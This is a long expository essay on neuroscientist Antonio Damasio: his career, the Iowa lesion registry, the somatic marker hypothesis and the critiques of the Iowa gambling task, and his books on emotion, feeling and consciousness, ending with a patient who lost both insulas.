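# Antonio Damasio: career, research, books and the turn to artificial intelligence

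## Career: Lisbon, Iowa and the University of Southern California

Antonio Damasio, born in Lisbon in 1944, is a neurologist and neuroscientist. He spent thirty years at the University of Iowa and now directs the Brain and Creativity Institute at the University of Southern California (USC). Philosophers, economists and general readers know him for his argument, based on patients with brain injuries, that people need emotion to decide well, and for his later claim that consciousness begins in bodily feeling.

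Damasio's work depends on a few terms. Researchers using the *lesion method* infer what a brain region does from what people lose after damage to it. The *ventromedial prefrontal cortex* is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, where damage can impair a person's decisions but leave measured intelligence intact. Damasio gives *emotion* and *feeling* his own meanings. An emotion is a set of bodily actions and changes that others can observe, while a feeling is the private mental experience of a state of the body. When a man turns pale at the sight of a snake, anyone watching can see his emotion, but only he has the feeling. *Homeostasis* is the body's regulation of its internal state within the range that keeps it alive, and *interoception* is the nervous system's sensing of the inside of the body.

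### Lisbon and Boston

In Jot Down's interview *Antonio Damasio*, Damasio recalled that for many years he expected to become a film director or a writer, and that neurology attracted him because people in the field were trying to understand the mind. *Damasio, Antonio R. (1944–)* (Ryan and King, 2018) lists a 1967 research fellowship at the Aphasia Research Center in Boston under Norman Geschwind, the American neurologist who explained many disorders of language and action as broken connections between brain regions. Aphasia, the loss or impairment of language after brain damage, became Damasio's first subject. He took his medical degree at the University of Lisbon in 1969 and did his residency in neurology at the University Hospital in Lisbon from 1970 to 1972.

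From 1971 to 1975 he ran the Language Research Laboratory at the Egas Moniz centre. According to the University of Lisbon Faculty of Medicine's *Egas Moniz Study Center*, this clinical neuroscience research centre had moved into the neurology department of Santa Maria Hospital in 1957, so the laboratory had patients nearby. Damasio assembled a set of tests there for sorting aphasic patients by how fluently they spoke and how well they could name things, repeat phrases and understand speech.

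His successors kept using those tests after he left. In *A perturbação das capacidades construtivas nos doentes afásicos*, Ferro, Castro-Caldas and colleagues used them to classify 326 right-handed patients, each with a single vascular lesion in the left hemisphere. They asked the patients to copy three-dimensional models using loose pieces, and used Damasio's 1973 scores from healthy people to define abnormal performance. About half of the patients built normally, as did 18% of those who could not carry out any spoken command on a standard comprehension test. A person could therefore lose nearly all language and still do well at a demanding task of another kind. Damasio's later argument about emotion has the same form, in which one ability is lost and another is spared.

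His doctorate, also from Lisbon, dealt with neurological disturbances of language and other symbolic functions. The Lisbon Academy of Sciences' *António Damásio* dates it to 1973. USC Dornsife's *Antonio Damasio* (2026), the record of his posts kept by USC's college of letters, arts and sciences, gives January 1974. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Antonio Damasio* and Ryan and King also give 1974, so that is the safer date. The earlier date may come from his book on the neurology of language, *Neurologia da Linguagem*, which was published in 1973, though nothing confirms this.

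### Iowa, 1975 to 2005

Damasio arrived at the University of Iowa in 1975 as a visiting assistant professor. He became an associate professor a year later and a full professor in 1980. From 1977 until he left, he also headed the neurology department's division of behavioral neurology and cognitive neuroscience, which dealt with how brain disease affects thought, language and behavior.

Iowa suited Damasio. The block-building test in the Lisbon study was partly the work of Arthur Benton, the psychologist who had built up neuropsychology at Iowa. The university dedicated a laboratory to Benton in 1978, according to Medicine Iowa's *Milestones in neurology and psychiatry*. Benton contributed standard tests, scored the same way for everyone, which show what a patient can and cannot do when his family can say only that he "isn't himself". The programme for the department's centenary (University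 of Iowa, 2019) includes a lecture with "the Benton-Damasio legacy" in its title.

He went on to head the whole department. According to Medicine Iowa, he was named chair in 1985, when his predecessor Maurice Van Allen's term ended; USC Dornsife dates the headship from 1 January 1986. He may have been appointed in 1985 and started the following January, but neither university's record confirms this. Both give 2005 as the end of his headship.

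Damasio and his wife and scientific partner, Hanna Damasio, first spent years studying perception, language and memory, and other scientists received that work well. He told Jot Down that his patients, among them the man his books call Elliot, then brought him back to emotion, the subject that made him famous, and he turned the whole laboratory toward it. People warned him that emotion was of no interest and that he would destroy his career. "I should have done it earlier," he said. He was recalling this decades later, after he had become successful, so his account calls for some caution, but the University of Iowa's *NeuroNotes* (2022) also places the start of the couple's thinking about emotion and cognition at Iowa and describes it as a challenge to long-accepted principles.

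### Hanna Damasio and the mapping of lesions

Hanna Damasio received her own medical degree at Lisbon in 1969 and trained there in neurology and neuroanatomy. According to USC Dornsife's *Hanna Damasio* (2026), she became an instructor at Iowa in 1976, an assistant professor in 1977, a full professor in 1985 and a Distinguished Professor in 1998. She directed the department's migraine clinic for about a decade and its Laboratory for Neuroimaging and Human Neuroanatomy from 1982 to 2004. Without that laboratory, the Iowa research on emotion would almost certainly have taken a different form.

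The lesion method requires knowing which abilities a patient has lost and where the brain is damaged. Tests like Benton's identify the lost abilities, but for most of the history of neurology, neurologists often had to wait for an autopsy to locate the damage. Computerized tomography, which builds cross-sections of the head from X-rays, and later magnetic resonance imaging let them see the damage while the patient was alive and could be tested.

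Locating a lesion takes more than a scan, however. Brains differ in size and folding, and the same structure looks different when the head is scanned at another angle. To establish that two patients have damage in the same place, researchers have to identify that place in both brains and map both lesions in common anatomical terms. Hanna Damasio developed methods for doing this and wrote the books from which others learned them. *Lesion Analysis in Neuropsychology* won a publishers' prize in 1989. *Human Brain Anatomy in Computerized Images*, whose second edition came out in 2005, was the first brain atlas to use computerized imaging data.

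She also used the methods to study questions of her own, in papers that Antonio Damasio did not co-author. In 2007 she, Nasir Naqvi, David Rudrauf and Antoine Bechara reported in *Science* that damage to the insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside the brain, disrupts addiction to cigarettes. In 2010 she and other scientists used lesion mapping to look for the brain systems behind general intelligence.

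### The patient registry

In 1982 the Damasios and Daniel Tranel, then a graduate student, formally set up the Iowa Neurological Patient Registry. *The Iowa Neurological Patient Registry*, an outline of the collection and of Mark Bowren's research with it, traces the registry's beginnings to the work of Benton and his colleagues in the 1950s.

Tranel explained the reason for it in Iowa Now's *Iowa’s ‘gold mine’ of discovery in cognitive neuroscience* (2013). He said the field had relied for 150 years on "glorious examples". Phineas Gage, a railway foreman, changed in personality after an iron bar went through his skull in 1848. Paul Broca described a patient in 1861 who lost his speech after a small lesion on the left side. A patient known as H.M. could form no new memories after surgery for epilepsy. But nobody can be sure that what held for any one of these brains holds for brains in general.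 Gage's injury was violent, H.M. had been ill before his operation, and either man might have been unusual to begin with.

The registry's staff enrol people who have had part of the brain destroyed by a stroke, injury, illness or operation. They map the damage from scans, take a medical history and give each person a long series of tests. Scientists studying a brain region can then compare patients whose lesions overlap in that region with participants who have no damage there.

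No two of these patients have the same lesion, and they differ in age, sex, schooling and the cause of the damage. This variety helps when researchers study them as a group. Suppose a dozen people have little in common except a damaged patch of frontal lobe, some from tumours and some from strokes or accidents, and nearly all of them show the same change of personality. Their ages and diseases can't explain the change, because those vary from one patient to the next. If people with damage elsewhere in the brain don't show it, the general strain of a brain injury can't explain it either. The researchers can then infer that the lost ability depends on the patch these patients share.

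Brain scanning in healthy people cannot support this claim by itself. Functional imaging, which became popular in the mid-1990s, detects the regions that are active while someone does a task, but a region can be active without being necessary. Ralph Adolphs, a neuroscientist who worked at Iowa before moving to the California Institute of Technology, told Iowa Now that the lesion method was therefore still an "indispensable complement", and that he knew of no other collection like Iowa's.

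Matched groups do not remove every difficulty. Strokes follow the arteries, so patients who share damage in one area often share damage in neighbouring areas, and researchers can attribute a deficit to the wrong one. Showing that an area is necessary for a function also doesn't prove that the area performs it, just as cutting a cable can silence a radio even though the cable doesn't make the music. Tranel also pointed out that patients with the same lesion and the same deficit can end up living very different lives, with some doing extremely well and others needing care.

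By 2013 the registry had enrolled thousands of people, and more than 500 were active members whom scientists could call in for new studies. Tranel said the registry had survived partly because most participants live in Iowa, are loyal to the university and tend not to move away, so he could test the same people again over decades.

The Iowa group also studied brain tissue. Damasio, the neuroanatomist Gary Van Hoesen and Bradley Hyman helped explain why Alzheimer's disease impairs memory. The disease fills certain nerve cells with tangles of protein, and the three found these tangles in the entorhinal cortex, the main route from the rest of the cortex to the hippocampus. The brain needs the hippocampus to form new memories, and damage to the entorhinal cortex cuts it off from the rest of the cortex. Damasio directed Iowa's Alzheimer's Disease Research Center from 1985, and Hyman later led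 an institute for neurodegenerative disease in Boston.

### The move to Los Angeles

In January 2005, *Creative Minds* announced that both Damasios would join USC that autumn and lead a new institute, then called the Institute for the Study of the Brain and Creativity (St. Pierre, 2005). The college had already signed 55 of the 100 senior scholars it planned to hire.

USC could offer the Damasios a brain scanner. The businessman David Dornsife, a USC trustee, and his wife Dana had given $8 million in 2003 toward a brain-imaging centre for research, which opened in 2004. USC Dornsife's *Brain Gains* reported that the college's dean, Joseph Aoun, called the centre pivotal to recruiting the couple. The Dornsifes then pledged another $5 million for two endowed chairs. Antonio became the first to hold the David Dornsife Chair, and Hanna the first to hold the Dana Dornsife Chair.

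The institute's plan covered governance, creativity and education. Its scientists would study how social emotions bear on economic, business and political institutions, including ethics. The creativity theme covered the making of films, music, literature, art and architecture, and might include why some people are more creative in certain fields than in others. The education theme was to apply findings from neuroscience about learning to the design of school curricula. The grouping makes more sense given how broadly Damasio used the word "creative". He told St. Pierre that creativity also takes in "the creation of social relations and of cultural institutions". By the summer he was describing the aim more narrowly, saying in USC Dornsife's *USC Neuroscientist Earns Asturias Award* that the critical part was to understand how emotion and reason interact when people make decisions in private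 and public life.

Accounts differ on when the institute was founded. The Lisbon Academy of Sciences and some general references give 2006, but USC Dornsife lists Damasio as the institute's director from 2 July 2005. Because this is his employer's dated record of the post, it should settle the matter. The endowed chairs date from 2006.

The move changed the evidence he worked with. The registry stayed in Iowa, where Tranel took over as director, and USC planned to do much of the new institute's research with functional imaging, whose findings the lesion method was supposed to check. Damasio still did some work with patients. He kept an adjunct post at Iowa, and in 2012 he, Hanna and Tranel published a paper on feelings that persisted after damage to the insula on both sides of the brain. But much of the work from Los Angeles, including papers on admiration, gratitude and sad music, was about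 the brain activity that accompanies a state of mind.

The institute's study of music training in children, part of its education theme, had a stronger design. Assal Habibi, the Damasios and their colleagues followed children over several years, comparing those who trained in music with others who trained in a sport. Children who take up an instrument may already differ from those who don't, for example in their hearing or home life, so the researchers tested the children before any training began. In 2014 they reported no differences between the groups before training on cognitive, social or neural measures. The young athletes also had regular practice and attention from adults, so a gap that opened up later would be hard to attribute to those things.

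In 2016 the group reported that auditory processing had developed faster in the children who were learning music, and in 2018 it reported changes in their brain structure, both in the fine detail of the tissue and on a larger scale. Hanna Damasio's profile at USC Dornsife describes this research as showing "conclusively" that music has an important influence on how children's minds and brains mature. The study's design doesn't support such a strong claim. The children's equal scores at the start make it less likely that existing differences explain the results, but families who choose music can differ from families who choose sport in ways that nobody measured, and only assigning the children randomly would address that problem.

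Antonio and Hanna have kept much the same roles that USC announced in 2005. Antonio directs the institute, and Hanna, first announced as co-director of the Dornsife imaging centre, is now its director.

### Honours and public office

Antonio and Hanna Damasio shared the Pessoa Prize in 1992. It was his first major honour, a Portuguese national award for a person prominent in the country's scientific, artistic or literary life. He didn't publish his first book for general readers until 1994, so the prize must have been for the research.

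In 2005 Damasio received the Prince of Asturias Award for Technical and Scientific Research, one of Spain's highest distinctions. The jury credited him with showing which areas of the brain decisively influence conduct, above all through emotion and feeling, and with improving the understanding of language and memory, according to the minutes in the Princess of Asturias Foundation's *Antonio Damasio Prince of Asturias Award for Technical & Scientific Research 2005* (2005). It also mentioned the fight against Parkinson's and Alzheimer's diseases and singled out his writing for the public. Fundación Bankinter's *Antonio Damasio* lists Hanna as a co-recipient, but the minutes name only him.

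In 2010 Damasio received the Honda Prize, an unusual honour for a neurologist, which a Japanese foundation awards for work that brings technology into harmony with people and their surroundings. In 2014 he won the University of Louisville's Grawemeyer Award in Psychology, which recognises a single influential idea, for his somatic marker hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, bodily signals learned from past outcomes steer choices, often before conscious reasoning. Lisbon, his native city, named a secondary school after him in 2013 and gave him its Medal of Honor in 2025.

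Damasio's work has been very influential, with 272,963 citations on Google Scholar by March 2026. Prizes and citations are a poor guide to whether the somatic marker hypothesis is correct, though, and that has to be judged from the experiments.

Damasio has held one public office, a seat on the Council of State, the Portuguese president's highest advisory body. The president, then Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa, picks five of its members. It is unclear when Damasio joined. USC Dornsife gives 2016, while other accounts give 24 April 2017 and say he replaced António Guterres. Guterres became Secretary-General of the United Nations in January 2017, which fits the later date slightly better but does not rule out the earlier one. When Rebelo de Sousa began his second term in March 2021, he reappointed Damasio, RTP Madeira reported. Damasio resigned in February 2024. Donn, in *Neuroscientist opts out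 of Council of State for personal reasons*, reported that the conductor Joana Carneiro took his seat.

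## The brain-injured patients and the gambling experiment with Antoine Bechara

The patient Damasio calls Elliot in his books appears in the scientific papers as E.V.R. He worked as an accountant until surgeons removed a tumour from his frontal lobe. The operation left his intelligence intact, but his decisions became ruinous. According to the news site Silicon Canals, he lost his job for spending whole afternoons deciding how to file a single document, and went into business partnerships that anyone else would have refused within minutes.

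In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) reported that he had a perfect score on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out an unstated sorting rule and drop it when the examiner changes it. His working memory was normal, and he was not impulsive. He solved the social problems and ethical dilemmas that researchers described to him about as well as anyone. Yet in his own life he often decided against his best interest and did not learn from the results.

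Other patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex had the same combination of good scores and bad choices. They also expressed and felt little emotion in situations where most people would react strongly. Damasio (1996) took this as his starting point in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*. Since the patients' knowledge, language, memory and attention were all normal, he reasoned that the loss of emotion was an important reason for their bad decisions. This was a reasonable guess, but one lesion can cause two separate problems, and it took experiments to find out whether the loss of emotion caused the bad decisions.

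### The reconstruction of Phineas Gage's injury

Damasio thought Elliot's case resembled that of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who had an iron bar driven through his head in 1848. Nobody examined Gage's brain when he died, but Harvard has his skull and the bar. In 1994 Hanna Damasio led a team that measured the skull, built a computer model of it with a typical human brain inside, and worked out which paths the bar could have taken between the holes in the bone. The team, which included her husband, reported in *Science* that the bar had probably damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides and missed the areas needed for speech and movement.

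The reconstruction made it plausible that Gage and Elliot had similar injuries, but it could not show which tissue Gage had lost. The brain's position in the skull varies from person to person, and bleeding and infection may have destroyed tissue far from the bar's path. In 2004 Peter Ratiu and colleagues used a scan of the skull to argue that the bar had damaged only the left frontal lobe. There are also few descriptions of Gage's behaviour, and nobody gave him tests like Elliot's. His case is a useful illustration of the hypothesis, but the evidence has to come from living patients.

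### How a somatic marker works

"Somatic" means "of the body". Suppose a man lends money to a charming acquaintance and never gets it back. When he discovers the loss, his stomach tightens and his heart speeds up. According to Damasio, his ventromedial prefrontal cortex then records a link between this kind of situation and this kind of bodily state. It stores only the link, because the body can reproduce the state when needed.

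A year later another charming person asks him for a loan. He recalls the relevant facts and imagines what might happen. At nearly the same moment, the stored link activates the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that helps produce emotional reactions, and his stomach tightens again. The brain areas that map the body register this change while he is picturing the loan, and the unpleasant feeling marks lending as a bad option. This returning bodily signal is the somatic marker, and a pleasant one would mark an option as good.

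The man may notice the marker as a gut feeling and treat it as a warning. Or he may notice nothing and just be less inclined to lend, perhaps because the reaction has changed the release of chemical messengers such as dopamine. Either way, he still has to think, but about fewer options. Damasio argued that without markers, all the options look about equally good, and a person has to reason through the possible outcomes of each. That is slow and easy to get wrong, which fits a man who spends an afternoon on one document.

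In Damasio's hypothesis, the body does not always have to react. In what he called the "as-if body loop", the ventromedial prefrontal cortex signals directly to the brain's body-mapping areas, which take on the pattern they would have if, for example, the stomach had tightened. He thought the loop through the body came first in evolution and that people may now use it less often than the simulated one. The as-if loop makes the proposed mechanism faster and the hypothesis more plausible as an account of everyday choices. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because if researchers find no bodily change before a good decision, a defender can always say that the brain simulated it.

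Damasio applied the hypothesis mainly to personal and social decisions, where outcomes are uncertain and past rewards and punishments matter. He did not intend it as a theory of the whole prefrontal cortex.

In an early experiment, the Iowa group measured skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes the sweat glands more active. Healthy people, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes and patients with ventromedial damage all responded normally to a loud noise or a deep breath. The researchers then showed them disturbing pictures, such as images of mutilated bodies, and only the ventromedial patients failed to respond. Their sweat glands worked, so the fault lay somewhere between seeing what a picture meant and reacting to it.

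### The card game

Damasio still had no laboratory test that patients like Elliot would fail. Antoine Bechara, who earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto in 1991 and came to Iowa as a research fellow, worked with the Damasios and Steven Anderson to develop one. Bechara later joined the Iowa faculty and moved to USC in 2005, the same year as the Damasios. USC Dornsife's decision neuroscience program lists him among its investigators.

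In the Iowa gambling task, a player gets a $2,000 loan of play money and sits in front of four decks of cards. The player turns over one card at a time from any deck and tries to make as much profit as possible. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty, and the player cannot know in advance which ones. The game stops after 100 cards, though the players are not told this. Ten cards from each deck work out as follows:

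| Deck | Winnings | Penalties | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | 10 × $100 = $1,000 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B (bad) | 10 × $100 = $1,000 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C (good) | 10 × $50 = $500 | Frequent and small, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D (good) | 10 × $50 = $500 | Rarer and larger, totalling $250 | +$250 |

A bad deck therefore loses $25 a card on average, and a good deck gains $25. The bad decks look better at first because they pay twice as much. Players can't calculate the exact averages as they go. The researchers asked some healthy people with superior memory and intelligence to keep track aloud, and even they could not give the net figures. Players instead have to form a rough sense of which decks are risky, much as people do with friends or business partners.

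Bechara and colleagues tested 44 healthy people, E.V.R. and six patients like him, whom they found through the Iowa registry. They also tested nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, several of whom had memory problems. The healthy players tried every deck, went back to the bad ones for a while and then moved to the good ones. The nine patients with damage elsewhere did just as well. E.V.R. and the six patients like him began like the healthy players but kept returning to the bad decks.

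He did no better when the researchers retested him a month later, the day after that and six months later. Five healthy people improved when they repeated the game. Damasio later wrote that the ventromedial patients lost their whole loan and had to borrow more. At the decks' average rates of gain and loss, a player would have to take 90 of the 100 cards from bad decks to finish $2,000 down, so his description may fit the worst games, or a low point partway through, better than a typical final score.

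The researchers had chosen the seven patients because they both had ventromedial damage and made bad decisions in life. The result therefore showed that the game could detect poor decision-making in people already known to have it, but not how many people with such damage would develop it.

Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were insensitive to the future and that immediate prospects controlled their choices. They tested two other explanations, that the patients found rewards irresistible or that penalties didn't bother them, by reversing the game so that the penalty came first and the reward was uncertain. The patients now avoided decks with large immediate penalties even when those decks paid off in the end, which neither explanation predicts. After a big loss in the original game, they left the deck for a while, as healthy people did, but came back sooner.

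This conclusion fits the patients' lives better than it fits the game. *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (Maia and McClelland, 2004) pointed out that a penalty in the original game arrives with the card that causes it, not many cards later. Better evidence of short-sightedness comes from experiments in which people choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of patients with brain damage, cites such experiments as further support for the conclusion.

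### Skin responses and hunches

If somatic markers guide players away from the bad decks, players' bodies should react before they choose. Bechara, Tranel and the Damasios tested this in seven patients and 12 healthy people in *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996). As the game went on, the healthy players began to show strong skin responses in the few seconds before taking a card from a bad deck. The patients showed no such responses, although they responded normally after losing money.

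The same four scientists then tested whether the body reacts before the player knows why. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), they recorded skin responses again, but stopped the game after 20 cards and every ten cards after that. Each time, they asked the players to say all they knew about the game and how they felt about it.

Players first turned over about ten cards without a penalty. From then until about card 50, the healthy players said they had no idea what was going on. The researchers called this the pre-hunch period, and reported that during it the players began to show skin responses before bad choices and to prefer the good decks. At around card 50 the players began to like or dislike certain decks and to guess which were risky. Of these players, 70% could explain by about card 80 which decks were good or bad, and why. The other 30% were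 never able to explain this, but still chose well.

Several patients also came to explain the game correctly, but they still showed no skin responses before risky choices and still chose from the bad decks. They had worked out for themselves which decks were bad, although Silicon Canals says that patients carried on even after someone told them. The paper concluded that unconscious biases guide healthy people's behaviour before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without those biases.

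### What the players knew

The first half of that conclusion holds only if the players really knew nothing when they said so. Tiago Maia and James McClelland, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted it. A vague question can miss what people know, because they may not mention a tentative idea.

They had 20 students play while answering the original questions and another 20 play while answering much more precise ones. The second group rated each deck, named the deck they would pick if they could use only one from then on, and estimated what each deck paid, how often it carried a penalty and how large the penalties were. From those estimates Maia and McClelland could calculate what a player believed a deck was worth per card:

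*expected net = winnings per card − (chance of a penalty × average penalty)*

For deck A, a player with perfect knowledge would calculate an average result of $100 − (0.5 × $250), or −$25, per card. The researchers compared each player's answers with the cards that player had seen, because the bad decks give better net results early in the game.

Most players could identify one of the best decks as early as the first round of questions, after only 20 cards. Their answers reflected the right strategy more reliably than their choices did. Almost everyone who chose well also gave estimates that justified the choice. One exception seemed to be playing at random, and another gave poor estimates but could explain in words what was wrong with a deck.

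The extra knowledge showed up because the questions were better, not because the students were unusually good at the game. Students who answered the original questions seemed to know less than the Iowa players, by the reading of the 1997 criteria that best matched the Iowa analysis, and 60% of them never reached the stage of explaining the game. Maia and McClelland also noted that the 1997 preference for good decks during the pre-hunch period was not statistically significant, which leaves very little evidence that players chose well before they knew anything.

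They did not claim to have ruled out unconscious influences. A player who can explain a choice when asked may not have used that explanation to make it. But if players have conscious knowledge as soon as they start choosing well, the game gives no reason to assume that anything unconscious came first.

The skin responses had another possible explanation. The bad decks in the original game also had the most variable results, so players may have sweated because they expected a large result, whether a win or a loss. Maia and McClelland cited a 2002 experiment in which Sabrina Tomb and colleagues made the good decks the more variable ones. Players then had larger skin responses before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them. The Damasios and Bechara answered that these responses could be positive markers. That is possible, but if a response comes before both good and bad choices, players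 cannot use it alone to tell them apart.

### The 2005 reply

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their critics had attacked the wrong claim. The hypothesis is that emotional signals help people decide. Whether players know the facts about the decks is a separate matter, and a player can be conscious of the facts, of the marker, of both or of neither. They said the main evidence came from patients whose intelligence was largely intact but whose emotional reactions were impaired. The game had added support, but they had not devised the hypothesis to explain its results.

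The reply is partly right. Damasio had allowed for conscious markers in 1996, and finding that healthy players know more doesn't help explain why patients who know the answer don't act on it. But the reply is also a retreat from the 1997 paper, which had presented the finding that biases come before knowledge as its main result. In 2005 the same scientists said that this was not the central feature of the hypothesis.

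They still argued that the skin responses began when players had at most a hunch. Maia and McClelland (2005) reexamined their own data and found that by card 50, on every measure, at least 80% of their players knew that the $50 decks were the good ones. The Iowa study had no statistically significant evidence that skin responses were larger ahead of bad choices before card 50. The responses could therefore have resulted from what the players knew.

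Bechara and colleagues asked their critics why, if knowledge causes the skin responses, patients who knew which decks were bad had none. Maia and McClelland answered that the brain damage might stop conscious knowledge from influencing either behaviour or bodily reactions. This would explain the patients' results without assuming that bodily reactions cause good choices, but nobody had shown that the damage had this effect.

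### Early winnings and the reshuffled decks

Another objection concerns the order of the cards. By Maia and McClelland's count, one of the bad decks pays $100 nine times in a row before its first penalty, a loss of $1,250. Anyone who plays it early learns to prefer it and then has to unlearn that preference. Psychologists call this reversal learning, and people with ventromedial damage are often bad at it even in very simple games that require no gambling strategy.

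Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested the idea by keeping the same winnings and penalties but reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer started well. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. Fellows and Farah concluded in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage* (2005) that trouble with reversal largely explained these patients' failure in the original game. They also found that patients with damage higher up and to the side of the frontal lobes did badly, although reversal did not explain their scores. The 1994 comparison group had included damage of that kind and had played normally, but it had only nine people, with lesions in several places.

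Bechara and colleagues accepted that different kinds of frontal damage can cause poor performance on the gambling task for different reasons. They argued that a person needs a "stop" signal to abandon a choice that used to pay, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They also noted that many ventromedial patients, including E.V.R., do very well on the Wisconsin test, although its sorting rule keeps changing. Maia and McClelland replied that switching from sorting by colour to sorting by shape is a different ability from reversing a learned choice, and depends on another part of the prefrontal cortex.

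The reshuffled game is the strongest evidence against Damasio's explanation of the gambling results. If patients choose badly because they have no markers to tell good decks from bad, they should still choose badly when the order of the cards changes. Calling the stop signal a marker preserves part of the hypothesis, but markers would then only help people change their minds. Even that may not require the body. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in selecting actions, and damage to the connected parts of the striatum also impairs reversal.

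### Which parts of the hypothesis survive

*Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* describes the game as a de facto standard in decision research, and a version is sold for clinical use. Later reviews repeat the original patient findings. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, on a disease that damages the frontal lobes, still uses the 1994 experiment to introduce how such damage affects decisions. The review of studies of patients with brain damage reports that ventromedial patients seem to base their choices on very recent outcomes and neglect the longer record, which would make them lose in the original game whether or not they lacked somatic markers.

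Damasio's observation about the patients has held up best. People can lose the ability to run their lives while keeping their intelligence, and many who do have also lost normal emotional reactions. People can also know the right choice and still not make it. Economists and philosophers who had treated emotion only as a source of error had good reason to take notice. However, Bechara and colleagues acknowledged that emotion can also mislead, and that these patients decide better than healthy people in certain tasks.

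The gambling experiments now give little support to the claim that unconscious bodily signals steer healthy players before they know anything about the decks. The broader claim, that signals from the body help cause good decisions, remains possible but unproved. Skin responses recorded alongside choices can't settle it, because the same judgement in the brain could produce both. A stronger test would be to change the signals that reach the brain from the body, without changing what the player knows, and see whether the choices change.

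## The books, from Descartes' Error to Natural Intelligence

Damasio's seven books for general readers came out between 1994 and 2026. In the first he argued that people need emotion to reason well, and in the latest he argues that consciousness comes from feeling. In between, he kept tracing feeling to older and lower parts of the brain. His evidence for the later claims is weaker than for the first.

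### Reason, self and feeling, 1994 to 2003

In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio (1994) recalled early advice that sound decisions came from a cool head. He grew up thinking of reason and emotion as separate brain systems, but patients like Elliot changed his mind. The error in the title is René Descartes' separation of mind from body. The book also introduced general readers to the somatic marker hypothesis. In *Review of Damasio, Descartes' Error*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1995) admitted that even people who had fought Descartes' view tended to treat the brain as the body's boss. In Nautilus' *Antonio Damasio Tells Us Why Pain Is Necessary*, Damasio called the book "completely timid" compared with what he was arguing by 2018.

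*Descartes' Error* was mostly about decisions. In *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), Damasio took up consciousness and described a self with three layers. The *protoself* is the brain's unconscious, constantly updated map of the state of the body. The *core self* arises when something changes that map. If a woman picks up a hot cup, her brain maps the cup, the change in her body and the connection between the two. For Damasio, this last map is a brief, wordless sense that the event is happening to her. The *autobiographical self* consists of her memories and plans, including the memory of burning her tongue yesterday. It depends on the core self, which can exist without it.

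Damasio supported this order with evidence from patients. People with severe amnesia can lose most of the autobiographical self and still be alert and follow what is in front of them. During certain epileptic seizures, a patient may get up and walk about without seeming to know what he is doing, and remember none of it later. Damasio concluded that such a patient is awake but has lost the core self and everything built on it. In *The Hint Half Guessed*, his 1999 review of the book, Metzinger explained Damasio's idea that the sense of self, though often faint, turns wakefulness into consciousness. The amnesia cases support the theory well, but the seizures are harder to interpret, because a patient who remembers nothing may have had experiences that his brain failed to store.

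In *Looking for Spinoza* (2003), Damasio focused on feeling. He had already distinguished it from emotion, but here he made the distinction central and argued that the emotion comes first. Trujillo (2026), in *António Damásio, el error de Descartes y el futuro de la mente*, puts the delay between the start of an emotion and the feeling at about half a second. Damasio's most striking case was a woman in Paris whose doctors were treating her Parkinson's disease with electrodes in her brain. When they switched on one contact, she looked sad and began to cry, and then said that her life was hopeless. She returned to normal soon after they switched it off.

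The case shows that electrical stimulation can set off the whole sequence in someone with no reason to be sad. It is weaker evidence that the emotion comes before the feeling, since a face can change faster than a person can describe a feeling. The distinction between emotion and feeling matters for Damasio's later books because an animal that looks frightened is showing an emotion but may or may not feel anything.

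### The move to the brainstem

In *Self Comes to Mind* (2010), Damasio revised the protoself, the lowest layer of the self. It had been unconscious in his 1999 account, but now it came with "primordial feelings". *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, a 2025 article on Damasio's work, describes these as spontaneous reflections of the body's regulation, such as hunger, thirst, pain and tiredness. Damasio traced them to the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord.

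Publishers Weekly praised some exquisite passages in *Self Comes to Mind* but found others too technical for most readers. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in a review discussed by the blog Conscious Entities, dismissed the book as minor variations on his earlier ones. Her complaint was partly fair, since Damasio kept the three layers of the self and had written about the brainstem before. But he made a real change by putting feeling into the lowest layer, which meant a creature could feel something before it had a core self.

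In *What Was I Thinking?*, published in the *New York Times*, the philosopher Ned Block (2010) objected that Damasio made phenomenal consciousness depend on self-consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to have a headache or taste chocolate, and many animals have it. Self-consciousness is the knowledge that one exists, which is sophisticated and perhaps only human. If phenomenal consciousness did depend on self-consciousness, an animal that cannot think about itself could not feel pain.

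Block reads Damasio's self as more intellectual than it is. Its lower layers require no language or reflection, so a mouse could have them. But part of Block's objection still holds. Even if every experience belongs to a self, that doesn't explain why chocolate tastes the way it does, or why it tastes of anything at all. Damasio needed a further argument to explain why there is an experience, because a theory of the self explains only whose experience it is.

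### A patient without insulas

The insula, the fold of cortex that the Iowa researchers had linked to smoking, was the main alternative to the brainstem as the proposed source of feeling. Imaging studies had shown that it was involved in both bodily and emotional feelings, and some scientists concluded that it was their only source. In *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013; published online in 2012) tested this claim in a patient who had lost both insulas to herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. They reported that all aspects of the patient's feeling were intact.

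The patient also had a sense of self and a sense of humour. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* reproduces an interview in which the examiner asked what he would think if his mind were really somebody else's, and the patient replied by asking when the brain transplant had taken place.

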